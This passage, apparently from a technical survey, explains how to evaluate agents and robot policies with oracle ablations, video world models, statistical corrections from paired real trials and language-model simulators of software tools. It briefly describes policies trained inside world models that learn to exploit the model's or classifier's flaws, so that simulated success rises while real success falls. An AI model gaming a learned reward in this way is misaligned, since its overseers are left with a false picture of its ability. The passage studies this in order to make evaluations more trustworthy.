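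Sometimes true information about the environment enters an evaluation less visibly. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes an agent that had to keep to a lane and avoid obstacles. Its obstacle avoidance dropped to 0 per cent when it no longer received privileged coordinates while running. The learned model's state became less informative about obstacles as it predicted further ahead. A classifier could detect obstacles fairly well from that state after a real observation, scoring 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its score dropped to 0.71 after 15 predicted steps. Anyone testing the agent with the coordinates supplied would have credited the model with an ability that came from the coordinates.

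An agent that uses an oracle only during training can work without it afterward. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, separate oracle access during training from access during testing. They ask a language model to solve planning puzzles and write out its steps in a fixed format. During training, a program finds the first illegal move, such as walking through a wall, and adds the correct list of legal moves for that position to the model's instructions. After 60 training problems, the instructions stay fixed and the model gets no more help.

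They compared this method with ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. One version of ReAct could ask a verifier about each proposed action during the test. The numbers are the percentages of 100 test problems that DeepSeek V3 solved:

| Method | Use of the oracle | 8×8 grid | 10×10 maze | Sokoban | BlocksWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 41 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
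| ReAct with a verifier | During the test | 45 | 5 | 0 | 51 |
| Fixed format without corrections | None | 33 | 16 | 13 | 48 |
| Fixed format with corrections | During training only | 89 | 21 | 20 | 66 |

ReAct gained surprisingly little from access to the verifier during the test. Learning that a move is illegal doesn't show the model which legal move leads to the goal, so a verifier's answers are much less useful than a simulator's predictions. The corrections from training helped more, although in the maze and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the fixed format alone gave much of the advantage over ReAct. Kumar and Cohen also tested unreliable corrections, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the maze. When half were wrong, the share of plans without an illegal move fell from 57 to 36 per cent.

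Oracle access during training can still leak test answers if the training and test problems overlap too much. If both use the same map, a correction that lists the open directions from one square also reveals part of the test answer. Testing on new maps prevents this.

An agent may also legitimately learn from the real outcomes of its past actions, because it will have access to such outcomes when deployed. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) presents LWM-Planner, an agent that records short facts after each episode, such as the position of a hole in the ice. A language model then uses these facts to propose actions, predict their results and estimate how good the resulting states are. The agent keeps a new fact only if it improves the model's predictions for the episode that just ended.

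Holt and colleagues divide the possible loss of return into three parts: what the facts leave out, what the search misses, and what the language model predicts wrongly. They use this division to motivate the design but don't measure the parts. An oracle ablation could estimate the third part by replacing only the predicted step with the real game, while the same language model still proposed the actions and judged the final states. The real game would reveal holes that the agent had never fallen into, so testers would have to report this score separately from the agent's score without the oracle.

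## Estimating a robot's success rate inside a video world model

Oracle ablation needs an environment that can undo an action, and a physical robot's workspace can't. Real trials are also slow, and distinguishing a policy with a 60 per cent success rate from one with a 70 per cent rate takes several hundred trials of each. Robotics groups have therefore begun to estimate success rates inside video world models and check the estimates with fewer real trials.

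As Ma and colleagues did, testers start each simulated trial from a real image, such as a photograph of a bowl and a carrot on a table, and let the policy and the video model respond to each other until a time limit. A person, a vision-language model or a trained image classifier then judges from the generated video whether the robot succeeded at the task. The estimated success rate is the share of successes over many trials, and testers compare it with the rate in real trials.

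The evaluation is closed-loop because the policy chooses its actions from the generated video, whereas the models in *WorldOracle* only replay recorded actions. If the generated carrot drifts two centimetres to the left, the policy reaches for it there, so a visual error also changes the robot's next action.

Simulated trials can take as long as real ones. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot video model that generates about 10 time steps a second on one graphics card, and each step covers a tenth of a second. A one-minute trial therefore takes about a minute to simulate. Simulation still saves time because many trials can run at once and nobody has to reset the table after each one.

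Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team evaluated its policies this way in 2025, in a simulator based on the video generator Veo. According to *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which cites that work as an example, video models still make mistakes when objects touch, so researchers have mostly used them for tasks with little contact. In those tasks, the main question is whether the robot follows the instruction.

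### Ranking policies and predicting their success rates

Testers use several measures of agreement between simulated and real success rates. If x<sub>i</sub> is the real success rate of policy i and y<sub>i</sub> is its simulated rate, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)(y<sub>i</sub> − ȳ) / √[Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)² Σ(y<sub>i</sub> − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It equals 1 if the pairs of rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. The mean absolute gap is the average of |x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>|.

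The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious the model's mistakes in ranking policies are. For each policy, testers find the other policies that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it. They record the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any of the misranked ones, or zero if there are none, and then average these numbers over all the policies.

The table shows the measures for four invented policies and two invented world models, with success rates in per cent.

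| Policy | Real rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 70 | 42 |
| Q | 50 | 75 | 47 |
| R | 60 | 80 | 66 |
| S | 70 | 85 | 63 |
| **Pearson correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **Mean absolute gap** | | 22.5 points | 4.5 points |
| **Mean maximum rank violation** | | 0 points | 5 points |

Model A is better for choosing a policy, because its success rates correlate perfectly with the real ones and it correctly ranks S first. But each of its rates is 15 to 30 points too high, so a company that requires 80 per cent success before it ships a robot would accept R, which really succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Model B is better for predicting how often a policy will work, because its rates are never off by more than 7 points, but it wrongly ranks R above S.

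All four measures can also miss errors that cancel out. If a model turns ten real successes into failures and ten real failures into successes, its overall success rate is right even though it got 20 trials wrong. Only a comparison of matched trials reveals these errors. Ma and colleagues made such comparisons using entries from more than 100 teams in a public competition. They chained 324,000 generated segments into complete episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each, and annotators compared each episode's outcome with the real one. Following the robot's actions throughout a long rollout mattered more than visual realism, and the models with the most realistic frames were not the best evaluators.

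### Agreement with a physics simulator

Agreement is highest in studies that use a physics simulator in place of the real robot. Davies and colleagues tested eight versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They ran each version from the same 300 starting positions in PrimeSim and in LIBERO, a simulator for robot arms. LIBERO determines success from the exact positions of the objects. In PrimeSim, a run counted as a success if an image classifier labeled even one frame as successful.

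The eight policies' success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 per cent. The policies ranked in the same order in PrimeSim, and the two sets of success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.99. The rates differed by 2.8 percentage points on average and by 7.0 at most. Two independent sets of 300 trials in LIBERO itself would differ by about 3 points on average by chance.

A comparison model, made by fine-tuning PrimeSim's base video generator on LIBERO data, did worse. Its correlation was still 0.91, but its mean gap was 8.3 points, and it underestimated the three best policies. They succeeded 79.0, 82.0 and 85.0 per cent of the time in LIBERO, but 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 per cent in the comparison model, so the best policy came last of the three. This is a serious fault because developers usually want to choose among their best versions, and the correlation doesn't show it.

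Davies and colleagues say the most important gap in their evidence is that they ran all their closed-loop tests in simulation. Their result shows that a learned model can replace LIBERO, a simulator that testers could have run directly, but not that it can replace tests on a physical robot, where cameras, objects and contacts may be harder to imitate.

*Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, reports a correlation of 0.994 across five versions of a policy, with a fine-tuned vision-language model as the judge. The reference success rates again came from a simulator, RoboTwin, and adapting the system to the tasks took 1,000 rollouts. Collecting that many on a physical robot would take about 40 hours at the OpenVLA project's rate of two and a half minutes per rollout. The same number of rollouts could test each of the five versions directly 200 times,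 with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. The adaptation would therefore be worthwhile only if the developers evaluated many more policies on the same tasks.

### Agreement with real robots

Yin and colleagues checked simulated success rates against those measured on a physical robot arm. They tested 18 policies, each with 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones. The tasks included putting a carrot into a bowl, stacking blocks and folding a towel. The policies had learned from human demonstrations of varying number and quality, so they differed in how often and in what ways they failed. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.88.

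That is lower than the correlations with simulators, partly because the real trials are noisy. With only 20 trials, the standard error of a real success rate can be as high as 11 points. If the policies' true success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect world model would have an average correlation of only about 0.91.

Much of the model's accuracy comes from its training data. A vision-language model proposed tasks, and a robot attempted them unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time. This produced 30 hours of recordings with many missed grasps, slips and collisions. Human demonstrations contain few of these, and models trained on demonstrations often "hallucinated success" when the real robot had failed.

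Yin and colleagues also compared models trained on six hours of each kind of data. On successful episodes, the image errors were nearly the same, at 0.082 for robot play and 0.084 for demonstrations. On missed grasps, they were 0.066 for play and 0.080 for demonstrations. A developer who checked only successful episodes would hardly see a difference between the two models, although the one trained on demonstrations is much worse at showing when a policy fails.

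### World models that reverse the real order

*Compression Forcing* (Huang, Kaushik et al., 2026) compared three video models on opening a drawer. The models share a basic design but compress earlier frames differently. Four policies with known real-world success rates each made 50 attempts in every model, and people judged the videos. The policies were three stages of RT-1, a robot policy from Google, and RT-1-X, a variant trained on data from several kinds of robot. All rates are in per cent.

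| Policy | Real robot | Compression Forcing | ElasticTok | SD-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, start of training | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| RT-1-X | 51.9 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| RT-1, partly trained | 70.4 | 54 | 40 | 36 |
| RT-1, fully trained | 81.5 | 64 | 48 | 32 |

The SD-VAE model reverses the order of the two best policies. The reversal could be chance, since the difference is only 18 successes to 16, but chance can't explain why the model's success rate for the fully trained policy is almost 50 points too low. Annotators counted a trial as a failure if they couldn't see whether the drawer was open, which may have lowered the rates in all three models.

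These figures also show that a world model can have a high Pearson correlation and still estimate success rates poorly. The correlation for Compression Forcing is above 0.999, although the model underestimates the success rates of the three working policies by 12 to 17.5 points. For SD-VAE it is 0.95, despite the reversed order and much larger errors. Without the policy from the start of training, which fails almost every time both in reality and in the model, SD-VAE's correlation drops to 0.46. Including one such policy in a test can therefore give a poor world model a high correlation.

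Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, found a clearer reversal. They tested three policies, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, on 17 tasks with published real success rates. Following the earlier WorldGym benchmark, they started from ten images per task and let each policy act for 40 generated frames. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged success from three of the frames. On 48 real episodes, it had agreed with the human labels 42 times and mistaken failures for successes the other six times.

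Scardecchia and Yang used video models that turn random noise into a picture over several passes. Fewer passes take less computation, so they tried both ten and two. They also varied the encoder, the network that compresses each frame before the video model predicts the next one. Three of the five models used encoders trained only to reconstruct the picture accurately. The other two used encoders that were also trained to make the compressed frames capture how the scene changes from one moment to the next.

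With ten passes, the correlation across all 51 combinations of policy and task was between 0.49 and 0.62, and the differences between the models were small enough to be due to chance. With two passes, the correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 for the three reconstruction-only models. These models now ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. The other two models kept the correct order, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.67. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern was the same when Scardecchia and Yang trained three of the models for twice as long.

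Testing only one policy would not have exposed the problem. Within each policy, the correlation between simulated and real success across the 17 tasks changed by at most 0.14 when the reconstruction-only models went from ten passes to two. Using fewer passes mainly affected how the policies compared with one another. Testers therefore need to check a world model with several policies and at the speed setting they will use in the evaluation, because a model validated at a slow setting may rank policies differently at a fast one.

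The errors also differ in direction. The comparison model in *PrimeSim* and all three models in *Compression Forcing* underestimated the success rates of good policies, whereas the demonstration-trained models in *PlayWorld* tended to show failures as successes. So a tester can't assume every simulated rate is too optimistic and subtract a safety margin.

### Policies unlike the ones already checked

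Suppose testers have measured the success rates of eight versions of a policy in the model and in reality, and the rates agree. All eight pick up a bowl by its rim. A ninth version pushes the bowl across the table. The agreement doesn't show whether the model can predict how a bowl slides, because none of the first eight pushed one.

Davies and colleagues' own results suggest that a model can rank familiar policies well but still be unreliable about movements that those policies rarely make. PrimeSim had ranked eight policies perfectly in the LIBERO simulator. On WorldSimProbe, a benchmark that also uses LIBERO, it scored 67.9 for following a wide range of arm trajectories but only 37.1 for predicting interactions such as pushing, pulling, rotating, shaking and dropping. Both were the highest scores among six models.

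Even a very regular error may not carry over to a new policy. In Huang and colleagues' results for Compression Forcing, the real success rate of each working policy is between 1.27 and 1.30 times the simulated one. Multiplying a new policy's simulated rate by 1.29 would work if that policy lost simulated successes for the same reasons and at the same rate. But if it grasped the drawer handle differently, the video model might show it failing more often, or succeeding when it would really fail.

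Training a policy inside the world model can also lead to model exploitation, as it did with Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent. Davies and colleagues trained a policy in PrimeSim for 200 updates, using the image classifier's classification as the reward. The policy's success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7 to 73.2 per cent, and PrimeSim's estimate rose from 60.1 to 71.9 per cent. The estimate remained accurate, but they had deliberately kept the training short, so the policy had little time to learn to exploit flaws in the video model or the classifier.

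*PlayWorld* reports that training a policy inside a video world model learned from robot play improved success on the physical robot by up to 65 per cent. Training inside a model learned from human demonstrations became unstable because the policy exploited failures that the model didn't capture, and real success rates fell. In both cases, only trials on the physical robot could show whether the training had worked.

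### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

A small number of real trials of the new policy can correct its simulated success rate. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. Suppose the policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. The testers also run 50 real trials, photograph the scene before each one, and start one additional simulated trial from each photograph. This gives 50 matched pairs:

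| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 32 | 9 | 41 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 |

The model predicted 41 successes where reality gave 33, so it was too optimistic by 8 in 50, or 16 points. Subtracting this from the 80 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 64 per cent. In general, the estimate is

p = m + (1/n) Σ(y<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>)

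where m is the success rate in the N unpaired simulated trials, n is the number of pairs, and y<sub>i</sub> and f<sub>i</sub> are the real and simulated outcomes of pair i (1 for success and 0 for failure). Its standard error is

√[s²/n + m(1 − m)/N]

where s² is the variance of the differences y<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>. Here the difference is −1 in nine pairs, +1 in one and 0 in the other 40, so s² = 10/50 − 0.16² = 0.1744. The standard error is √(0.1744/50 + 0.16/1,000) = 0.060, or 6.0 points.

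The 50 real trials alone would have given an estimate of 66 per cent with a standard error of 6.7 points. Adding the 1,000 simulated trials lowered the standard error to 6.0 points, about as much as adding a dozen real trials would have. Even an unlimited number of simulated trials would lower it only to 5.9 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 50 pairs.

Better agreement between the paired trials would help more. In the next table, the number of pairs that disagree varies, but the totals stay at 41 simulated and 33 real successes, so the corrected estimate is always 64 per cent.

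| Simulated success, real failure | Simulated failure, real success | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 5.3 points |
| 9 | 1 | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 2 | 6.7 points |
| 14 | 6 | 8.7 points |

With 12 disagreements, the simulated trials add nothing to the 50 real ones. The bottom row shows roughly what would happen if the simulated outcomes were unrelated to the real ones, in which case the correction makes the estimate worse. A world model can predict every policy's average success rate fairly well and still be useless for this purpose if it can't predict which trials will succeed.

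Testers can avoid this loss by giving the simulated results less weight. The corrected estimate also equals the real success rate plus the difference between the two simulated rates, or 66 + (80 − 82) = 64 per cent. The simulated success rate was 2 points higher on the 50 paired scenes than on the other 1,000, which suggests that the paired scenes were slightly easier than average. Multiplying this 2-point adjustment by about 0.6, which is close to the best weight for these data, changes the estimate to 65 per cent, with a standard error of 5.7 points. If the simulated outcomes were unrelated to the real ones, the best weight would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the real trials.

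The correction accounts for the judge's errors as well as the video model's, if the testers determine the real outcomes reliably. But the 50 real scenes must be drawn at random from the same kinds of scenes as the 1,000 simulated ones. If the testers use only tidy tables in the real trials but also simulate cluttered ones, the correction will apply only to tidy tables. They also have to collect new pairs for each new policy, including any version trained further inside the video model.

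Chance limits the gain even for an excellent world model. If a gripper holds a slippery cup about half the time from exactly the same starting position, a simulated trial and a real trial will often end differently although the model's probabilities are correct. Comparing two policies is harder. With 50 pairs for each policy and the same level of agreement, the standard error of the difference between their corrected success rates is about 8.5 percentage points, too large to distinguish a policy that succeeds 64 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 70 per cent.

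## Simulating a software environment with a language model or a rule-based program

Software is easier to copy than a robot's workspace, because the environment is itself a program. When an agent calls a tool, such as a command that deletes a folder, testers can have a program carry out the call or have a language model write the reply that the program would probably have given. The program or model that supplies the reply is the test's transition oracle.

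A sandbox keeps the results of earlier commands on its disk, while a language model has to infer them from the conversation. For example, deleting a 30 GB `tmp` folder frees only 22 GB if a program still has an 8 GB scratch file open there. If the conversation doesn't mention the open file, the model will probably reply that the deletion freed 30 GB.

There is also a middle way, in which a language model writes the simulator as code once and testers then run the code.

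| | Program that executes the call | Language model that writes the reply | Program that a language model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Someone has to install or build it, but each call is cheap | Little to set up, but each call costs a model query | A few model queries at the start, then each call is cheap |
| Coverage | Only the calls its authors implemented | Any call, including ones the model knows nothing about | Only the calls in the generated code |
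| Repeatability | The same state and call give the same result, apart from clock times and random numbers | The same call can get different replies | As for any program, once someone has saved the code |
| Hidden state | Stored exactly | Inferred from a description and the conversation | Stored, but only for the variables that the code includes |
| Typical error | A missing feature, often with an error message | A plausible reply that is wrong | A wrong rule that applies every time |

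Language models are attractive mainly because they can simulate a wide range of environments. A company can't install a copy of its bank's payment service in a sandbox, but a tester can describe the service in a paragraph and have a language model imitate it the same day. A single model such as Qwen-AgentWorld can also stand in for several environments that would otherwise each need their own software.

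### Right replies and wrong states

A simulator can get two parts of a tool call wrong, the reply that the agent reads and the stored state after the call. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. It has 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a fund manager's records and a phone login service. For each call, a language model was given the complete stored state, the call and the tool's source code, and it wrote the reply and a list of changes to the state. The researchers applied those changes to the old state and compared the result with what the program had produced when it executed the call. Both scores require an exact match.

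The set-up is artificial, since anyone who has the code can run it. But it means the model does not have to infer hidden state, so the remaining errors are mostly failures to work out what a call does. The test covered seven models with reasoning switched off. Of the 400 calls, 100 changed nothing, either because the tool rejected them or because they only read data. The table gives the percentage of calls for which each model predicted the correct state, and the last column gives the percentage of correct replies. The bottom row shows a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for this task.

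| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | All states | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 22 | 8.5 | 4 | 32.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 46 | 17 | 24 | 42.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 40 | 17.5 | 26 | 42.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 48 | 17.5 | 18 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 40 | 12 | 16 | 37.8 | 25.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 50 | 16 | 22 | 41.8 | 33.0 |
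| GLM-5 | 100 | 44 | 14 | 28 | 41.0 | 80.5 |
| Specialised 4B model | 99 | 58 | 23.5 | 12 | 45.3 | 79.5 |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because a simulator that always predicted "nothing changes" would score 100 per cent there. It would score 25 per cent overall, only 7.5 points below DeepSeek-V3.2.

Accuracy falls steeply as the number of changes grows, then partly recovers. The best of the seven models got 72 per cent of states right when one field changed, 4 per cent when five changed, and 50 per cent when seven changed. Liu and colleagues attribute the recovery to the kind of call. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar makes ten changes, but they all follow one pattern, so they are easier to get right than five unrelated changes. All six models whose answers the researchers examined got that call right. Accuracy also fell and then partly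 recovered in a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes. The models got 53 to 81 per cent of states right at one change, 1 to 6 per cent at five, and 6 to 24 per cent at seven.

Some failures are unavoidable because many tools record the time of a call, which a model cannot predict. These timestamps appear in about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Excluding those failures would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy on such calls from 19 to about 25 per cent, so timestamps explain only a small part of the low accuracy.

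Turning on reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on state-changing calls from 10 to 19 per cent. The other six models changed by less than 3 points. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current simulators are probably more accurate than these results suggest.

The specialised model has 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth of Qwen3.5's size, and was trained on 6,230 examples from other environments. It beat Qwen3.5 by only 12 calls out of 400, which could be chance, but it takes far less compute to run. A version trained only on state-changing calls scored even higher on states, at 47.5 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that score would have picked it. However, it got every reply wrong when a call failed or changed nothing, so an agent would have received the wrong message every time it made a mistake.

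Liu and colleagues also put the specialised model into a pipeline that generates new environments and keeps those that reach a pass mark. The pipeline kept 204 environments with this model and 191 with large models. This is weak evidence of quality, because a more lenient checker would also let more environments through. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is partly circular.

### A login that only seems to work

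One call in the benchmark checks a one-time password in the phone login service. When the program executes this call, it changes five fields. It sets a flag to "verified", stores the time, updates the record of attempts, marks the password as used and updates the session.

DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply. They also predicted the last three changes correctly, but they left out the flag and the time. In their version of the service, the password is used up but the flag still isn't set. The agent reads that the login worked and carries on. If a later tool checks the flag, it will reject the agent's request, and the agent can't send the same password again. Anyone reading the transcript will probably blame the agent.

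None of the seven models got this state completely right, although six wrote the right reply. Qwen3.5 came closest, with all five fields and a clock time 34 seconds off. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes, and its reply was wrong too.

The example is typical. When DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro got the state wrong on calls with five changes, the reply was still exactly right in 73 to 90 per cent of cases. A tester who checks a simulator by comparing its replies with recorded ones will miss most of these errors.

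Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 have low reply scores largely because they often returned a bare message, such as "Security not found", without the structured wrapper that the program adds. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer simulators, since a monitor that compares replies would detect more of their errors. This seems doubtful because the wrapper was often missing even when the state was right, so the monitor would flag those cases too. A monitor with access to the true reply could also usually check the true state.

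Other errors came from general knowledge that didn't apply. In one call, an agent added three wildlife sightings to a database, and the program accepted them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates entered within a minute of each other, although their timestamps were more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, although all three latitudes were valid. In another call, four models gave a piece of returned equipment the same sensible-sounding status, but that status doesn't appear in the tool's code.

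Shared mistakes like these limit what testers can learn by comparing language models with one another, because the models can agree and still be wrong, as an ensemble of networks can. In all these cases, a prediction counts as right if it matches what the program did. A real wildlife database may well reject duplicates. If the benchmark's program was supposed to do so and its author forgot, a model that predicted the rejection of actual duplicates would lose points even though its prediction was more realistic than the oracle's output.

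### When success carries over to the real environment

In ordinary use, a language model has to track the state from the conversation, because it doesn't receive the full state before every call. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Word to World*, using five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), a shopping site (WebShop) and a collection of online tools (StableToolBench). They fine-tuned two small open models on 40,000 recorded episodes for each of the first three environments, 70,000 for the shopping site, and 160,000 single calls for the online tools.

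They then let seven agents work in the simulated versions and replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they work directly in the real environment. The table gives the results for the simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, with success rates averaged over the agents. All columns except the last are percentages.

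| Environment | Exact next reply, best model without fine-tuning | Exact next reply, fine-tuned | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77 | 99.9 | 62 | 58 | 59 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73 | 98.6 | 45 | 42 | 41 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49 | 70.6 | 99 | 100 | 92 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66 | 79.1 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 0.67 |
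| StableToolBench | 0 | 48.9 | – | – | – | – |

The models without fine-tuning received three examples first. The exact-match scores for TextWorld are low partly because the same room can be described correctly in several ways.

Li and colleagues conclude that language models can simulate structured worlds reliably but drift in open-ended ones. Access to hidden state probably explains part of the difference. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator received the environment's initial configuration, which can include things the agent hasn't seen yet, such as the contents of a closed drawer. In WebShop, it had to invent search results because it had no access to the catalogue.

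A simulator with a reply accuracy of 98.6 per cent can still be unreliable over a long test. If its errors were independent, it would get every reply right in only about two-thirds of 30-command runs.

The averages also hide large errors for particular agents. In SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 66 per cent of the time in the real environment but 46 per cent in the simulation, while GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 37 per cent of the time in the real environment and 50 per cent in the simulation. A developer who compared the two in the simulation would have chosen the weaker agent, even though the simulator's replies were almost always exact and the consistency ratio was above 0.9. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time in the simulation, but only 69 per cent of its runs worked when replayed in the real environment.

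The simulated shop has the worst consistency ratio but ranks the agents better. Its ranking differs from the real one only by two swaps of adjacent agents. Its success rates are mostly too low, by 18 points for GPT-5. Like some of the video models for robots, it is therefore better for choosing an agent than for predicting its success rate.

When Li and colleagues started the shop simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The search results contain the facts that a model can't infer, and what happens after a click is much easier to predict. On the file server, testers could similarly run harmless commands for real, such as those that list files, links and open programs, and simulate only the deletions. This works only if someone thinks to run the right listing, because a list of folder sizes gives the simulation no information about the symbolic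 link.

The choice of agents used to produce the training data also matters. The simulators in the table learned only from GPT-4o's episodes, and weaker agents take actions that GPT-4o rarely takes. In a smaller experiment on SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared training on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes with training on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. The mixed data raised the consistency ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, from 0.49 to 0.81. The average ratio across the four agents in the mix barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.79. Testers often most want to examine careless agents, so the training data should include those agents' mistakes.

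An imperfect simulator can still help agents choose actions. When agents could use the simulated shop up to twice to check whether a purchase would succeed before making it, the real success rate rose for all seven agents, by 1 to 16 points. An error in such a check can spoil at most one purchase, but an error in an evaluation can distort the choice of agent.

All this training data came from environments that already run as programs. Accuracy in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld levelled off at around 20,000 episodes, but for the online tools it was still rising at 160,000 calls. Someone who can record that many real episodes usually has a working environment to test in, so they would train a simulator mainly for speed, lower cost or the ability to undo actions.

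### Finding the point where a simulation fails

In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but their method is still useful. They took plans known to work in 31 text environments, with tasks such as washing clothes and forging a key. They had the language model simulate the last 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of each plan, after carrying out any earlier steps in the environment itself. The model then had to predict the final score, whether the game was over and whether the agent had won.

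Accuracy fell as the simulated part grew, but long plans were not always harder than short ones. Performance depended more on how well the model knew the subject and on a few difficult steps. For the file server, testers could run the first 20 of 30 commands in the sandbox and simulate the last 10, then start the simulation earlier each time until its predictions no longer match the sandbox's results. This would show how long a simulation they can trust and which commands make it fail.

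Yang and colleagues tested only correct plans, so they measured how often the model rejects a good plan but not how often it accepts a bad one. They acknowledge this gap, which is serious because a simulator that predicted success for everything could have looked excellent. On the file server, rejecting a good plan wastes some disk space, but accepting a bad one can break payroll. Testers therefore need to include plans that look sensible but fail, such as the one that deletes all three folders.

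### Having the language model write the simulator

If a language model writes the simulator as code, testers can save the program, read its rules and rerun it. The same call in the same state then gives the same result, unless the code draws random numbers. This makes it easier to compare two versions of an agent, because when a language model instead writes each reply, part of any difference between their scores may come from the simulator.

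A rule-based simulator is repeatable only once its code exists, because a language model may write different code each time it is asked. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine small games into formal models, with states, actions and transition probabilities. They sent each request three times, with identical wording and the temperature at 0, the setting that should give the least variation. All three results had the same structure in only 15 of the 45 combinations of language model and game. Two test teams that each generate a simulator from the same description may therefore test in different environments.

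A generated simulator can also run perfectly but describe the wrong situation. Of the 135 game models, 134 passed a strict mechanical check, which tested, for example, whether the probabilities add up to 1 and every action leads somewhere. Only 28 had exactly the same structure as the researchers' reference. The average score was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match.

In the games, the usual error was adding things. Claude Opus 5 produced 27 models that all passed the mechanical check, but their average match was only 0.17. For one bidding game, it added bid levels that the instructions ruled out, and the model grew to 101 states. In more open-ended situations, four of the five language models tended to leave things out instead. Either error can change a test, because a planner may choose an action that doesn't exist in the real environment, and it can't avoid harming a person whom the model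 omits.

These match scores probably exaggerate the problem. Each reference is only one reasonable way to describe a game, so a model that splits one state into two loses points even if it predicts the same events. Djaffal and colleagues didn't compare the generated models with recorded events or measure whether plans made in them fail, but testers can do both for software.

### Testing generated code on real transitions

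In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators of four Atari games from recordings of play. They gave the model the most informative moments, such as collisions and disappearing objects, and a file listing the game's objects, legal actions and fixed layout. They tested the resulting programs on recorded transitions the model had not seen and kept the most accurate one for each game.

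For the final comparison, they started the generated program and the real game emulator from the same saved state and held down the same button in both for 8 frames, or 16 in one game. They counted a prediction as correct if the player ended at exactly the same pixel in both. They tested two other methods the same way: a language model that predicted the result directly, and PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small generated rules. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over runs with five different planners.

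| Game | *Mind-Studio* program | PoE-World | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 91 | 36 | 7 |
| Alien | 34 | 28 | 2 |
| Skiing | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 19 | 9 | 22 |

Code has a clear advantage here, because moving an object by a fixed number of pixels per frame is arithmetic. The exception is Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, ropes and platforms. The results for each button, from the runs with one of the planners, show why. The language model was right 99 per cent of the time when the player pressed nothing or fire, and never right when the player moved left or right. The generated program was right about half the time for left and right, and always wrong for fire.

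A single wrong rule can produce a result like the score of zero for one button. Suppose a generated file-server simulator contains the rule that deleting a folder frees the folder's full size. It will report 30 GB for `tmp` in every run, although only 22 GB come free because the scratch file is still open. Repeating the test will make the estimate more precise but won't reveal the error, and a planner that searches for the highest return can rely on the error every time. Recorded transitions reveal it only if they include a deletion with a file still open.

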